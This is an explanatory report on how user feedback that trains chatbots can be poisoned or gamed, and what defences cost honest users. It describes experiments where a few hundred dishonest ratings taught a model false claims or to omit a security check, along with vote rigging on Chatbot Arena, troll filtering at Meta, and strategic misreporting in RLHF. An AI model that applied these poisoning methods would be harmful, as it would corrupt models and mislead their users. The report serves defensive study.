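A company that lets the public influence a model also lets malicious users try to make it worse. Experiments on small models show that a few hundred dishonest ratings can teach a model a false claim or a bad habit, at least when honest users rarely rate answers on the same subject. Nobody outside the companies knows how well this would work on a commercial chatbot.

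People give misleading feedback for different reasons. Trolls do it for fun, often crudely and on many topics. Someone poisoning feedback wants a particular result, such as a chatbot that recommends their brand of flour, and may rate everything else fairly. Other users exaggerate their real preferences to gain influence, like a baker who rates a slightly long answer as terrible.

Open campaigning by users is legitimate, but it can look similar to poisoning in the data. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of GPT-4o's admirers begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the model. OpenAI said that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 it had considered feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. As in many poisoning campaigns, these users were few, agreed with one another, and wanted something most people had not asked for.

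### What a few hundred false ratings can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers who could only write prompts and rate the answers, like any other user. In the main experiments, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 contained dishonest feedback, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest feedback.

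One attack promoted a false claim about an invented animal called a "wag". Given a true statement and a false one, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

Guessing between two statements would give 50%, so the lower figure suggests that the model had lost its preference for the truth without firmly adopting the falsehood. The effect was clearer with false financial news. The model chose the false headlines about 81% of the time after training, compared with 34% without any dishonest examples.

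The number of dishonest examples mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 of them among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the dishonest examples all push the model in the same direction, while most honest feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

This helps explain why a careless or spiteful annotator may do less harm than a determined user. When a few annotators sabotage their work, the result barely changes, because honest annotators are judging the same pairs. But honest users have no reason to rate answers about wags, so a hundred false ratings might be all of the feedback on that subject even if they are only 1% of the total.

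The attack instilled bad habits more easily than invented facts. When the researchers simply asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer, even after training on 5,000 examples of which 40% were dishonest. With 10,000 examples, half of them dishonest, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. But with only 200 dishonest examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something new.

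The training method also mattered. When trained with DPO instead of KTO, the model chose the false claim about wags in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 5% of open-ended answers. The multiple-choice figure is far below KTO's 51% to 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

The experiments used only open models and could not test safeguards that a commercial developer may have. They also used thousands of examples, so they don't show that 100 false ratings would still matter among 100 million. They do show that a company can't assume its model is safe just because honest users greatly outnumber dishonest ones.

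### Attempts on real products

The best-documented campaigns are against spam filters. Gmail learns partly from users who report that a message is or isn't spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between late November 2017 and early 2018. People can also use ratings to harm a rival or an enemy. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the ranking of CNN's app.

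Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after users got it to post offensive messages. They did this through conversation, not a rating button, and Tay either learned from their messages or simply repeated them.

Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models, is closer to the feedback that trains chatbots. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in an offline simulation that, without defences, roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. The site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users, and its developers were adding logins and more bot checks. These measures make an attack harder but may not prevent it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in its experiments that filtering out suspicious votes reduced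 the effect of rigging, but the best tactics still raised a model by more than six places.

### How Meta tried to separate helpers from trolls

Meta studied the problem while running BlenderBot, its public research chatbot. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated groups of users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. In most tests, half the users were trolls. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 labelled messages and measured its errors on correctly labelled messages.

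To find trolls, they trained a model on part of the data and had it predict the labels in the rest. One filter removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another also looked at each user's record and removed all the labels from anyone who disagreed too often. The table shows the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering.

| Users in the pool | No filter | Filter by label | Filter by label and user | Perfect removal of trolling |
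|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half trolls, who mislabel 80% of messages | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half trolls, who submit subtle abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Checking users' records helped with ordinary trolls because they tend to misbehave repeatedly. But only 54% of the examples the better filter removed were trolling, so nearly half were sound. Filtering also did slight harm when all users were honest.

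Both filters made matters worse against trolls who labelled subtle abuse as safe. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the data lacked correctly labelled messages of the same kind. A similar lack of honest feedback helped the false claims about wags succeed.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar filter to 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot's real users. About 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot, but much of their feedback seemed genuine. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the chatbot messages these people had liked, compared with 92% for other users. For messages marked as off topic, the figures were 36% and 39%. A company that ignored everyone who was rude to its chatbot would therefore lose many useful ratings.

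A reward model trained on the raw ratings told good messages from bad with 80.7% accuracy, and removing suspect users raised this only slightly, to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels instead gave 88.8%, and combining them with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. But crowdworkers also labelled the test data, so the comparison favours their idea of a good message.

This kind of filter learns what is normal from the same ratings it is checking, so if enough trolls coordinate, honest users become the outliers. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes having several users rate each message and using a statistical method to infer both the correct labels and the different types of rater. In experiments, this worked even when trolls were the majority, provided they were consistent. Once the system identifies a rater who always gives the wrong label, that rater's labels are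 as informative as correct ones. But most chatbot conversations are private, which makes it hard to have several people rate the same message.

### When exaggeration pays

Users who exaggerate are harder to identify, because their ratings reflect something they really want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters, retold here with bakers. The first baker cares only about technical detail and the second only about plain language. The company estimates how much each baker would like two possible answers and picks the answer with the higher total.

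| Answer | First baker, honest | Second baker, honest | Honest total | First baker, exaggerating | New total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Technical | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both bakers vote honestly, the company picks the balanced answer. But the first baker can pretend to dislike plain language by voting against plainly worded answers, even detailed ones. The balanced answer's estimated score then drops to 0, and the company picks the technical answer. This raises the first baker's real satisfaction from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers the second baker's from 0.50 to 0.

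Ordinary pooled training can reward similar tactics. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators have an incentive to misreport once they understand how the system combines their judgements. Under the Borda count described earlier, the 60% of bakers who wanted the technical explanation could have made it win by ranking the practical tip last instead of second.

A training method is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, any strategy-proof method will in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic result in voting theory that, roughly, a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. With ten raters, following one person could mean choosing an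 answer that is perfect for them and useless to the other nine, even if a slightly different answer would have pleased everyone. If the rule can only choose between two fixed options, both could be bad.

Giving up strategy-proofness is also risky. The researchers showed that a single strategic rater could make the outcome of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect the worst-off group, can also be manipulated.

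Their proposed compromise estimates how much weight each person puts on each quality of an answer, then uses the median weight. Suppose five users put weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on brevity. If the last user exaggerates by reporting 9, the average rises from 0.38 to 2, but the median stays at 0.3. That user could move the median only by reporting a weight below 0.3, which would make answers longer.

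This method is only approximately strategy-proof, because the company has to estimate the weights from a limited number of ratings. The limit on what someone can gain by lying halves each time the number of ratings per person quadruples. With enough people and enough ratings from each, the result approaches the highest possible average satisfaction. But the proof assumes that the model can adjust each quality independently, whereas more technical detail usually makes an answer longer. Most users also rate too rarely for a company to estimate their preferences well.

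Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine rules that count only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggeration has no effect. They find that ordinary RLHF comes close to such a rule if people always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those that users ask. The model then in effect answers as a randomly chosen rater would. The two-baker example differs because the company always picks the answer with the highest total.

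Ignoring how strongly people feel can badly hurt a minority, as in the earlier Pell Grants example. If most users slightly prefer answers in tables, tables win the vote, no matter how much they hinder a blind user whose screen reader garbles them. The median weight would also favour tables.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, for one family of these rules, such losses can be arbitrarily large compared with the best outcome. In four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and chatbot answers, the losses were limited because strong minority preferences rarely opposed weak majority ones. Still, both the strategy-proof rule and ordinary RLHF left some people in the chatbot data worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

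### What the defences cost honest users

The simplest defence is to cap how many ratings each account can contribute, or to give each additional rating less weight. Bursztein recommends both. With a cap of ten, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 200 false ratings. This makes an attack harder, but Bursztein notes that such limits have created a busy market in fake accounts.

A cap also most affects small groups whose members each submit many ratings. If 20 Welsh speakers each rate 100 answers in Welsh, a cap of ten per person cuts their contribution from 2,000 ratings to 200, while a million English speakers who rate one answer each lose none. Applying the cap separately to each language or topic would be fairer, but it would also give more influence to an attacker who chose an obscure subject.

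Trust scores try to measure whether each person rates carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and record how often they choose the stronger. Their formula is

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the rate at which attentive users choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and someone clicking at random picks it 50% of the time. The company then trains only on ratings from users with high scores.

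The method's main version assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers might choose each model half the time and get the same score as someone tossing a coin. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails, but a small group may not provide enough data. Chance also affects the score. Over 20 comparisons, an attentive user should pick the stronger model about 14 times and a coin-tosser about ten, but either count could easily be off by two. The score also does little to identify someone who is honest on most topics and lies about one.

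Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those reversals may have been corrections. But people can also be inconsistent because a question is difficult or touches on conflicting values, and a filter can't easily distinguish that from carelessness.

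A company could instead check users' ratings against those of annotators. In the test reported in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, so keeping only the ratings they agreed with would have discarded 30% of the likes. The rule was strict, because one dislike from any of three crowdworkers counted as disagreement. A more serious limitation is that users are valuable partly because they know things annotators don't. AI judges have the same limitation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that they often missed improvements that came from user feedback.

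Filters can also work better on some types of task than on others. Kongsilp took a model that classifies users' reactions and retrained it nine times, leaving out one type of task each time. On the omitted type, the model misclassified between 0.5% and 8.1% of negative reactions as positive, although the target was at most 3%. A stricter filter would make fewer such mistakes, but in Kongsilp's shopping experiments the strictest one left very little training data.

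Testing the updated model before its full release avoids having to judge each user. Bursztein recommends comparing the old and new versions on the same traffic, trying the new one on a fraction of users, and requiring it to pass a trusted set of test cases. Users must not be able to influence that test set. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studied a system that writes rules for itself based on feedback. With clean test data, none of the attacker's exact rules was good enough to replace the existing ones. When 5% of the test data was poisoned, one replaced an existing rule and remained in place.

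Even a clean test catches only the problems it covers, as the unchanged knowledge scores in the wag experiment show. It can also block changes that honest people want. If the test cases treat Nigerian English as a mistake, an update that Nigerian users asked for will score worse. A trial on a fraction of users can also miss important effects, because a change that greatly helps 1% of them may barely alter the average.

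A company can also limit the damage by giving ratings less influence. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta uses predicted reactions only to help rank possible training examples for its character chatbots. A personal adapter can confine a user's ratings to that user's own chatbot. Both methods also limit how much an honest minority can change the model for everyone.

It would probably be fairer to have a person investigate unusual groups of ratings before the company discards them. Most of these filters would flag twenty blind users who all vote against tables, since they agree with one another and disagree with nearly everyone else. A reviewer who read their comments, or tried the answers with a screen reader, would quickly find out why they voted that way.
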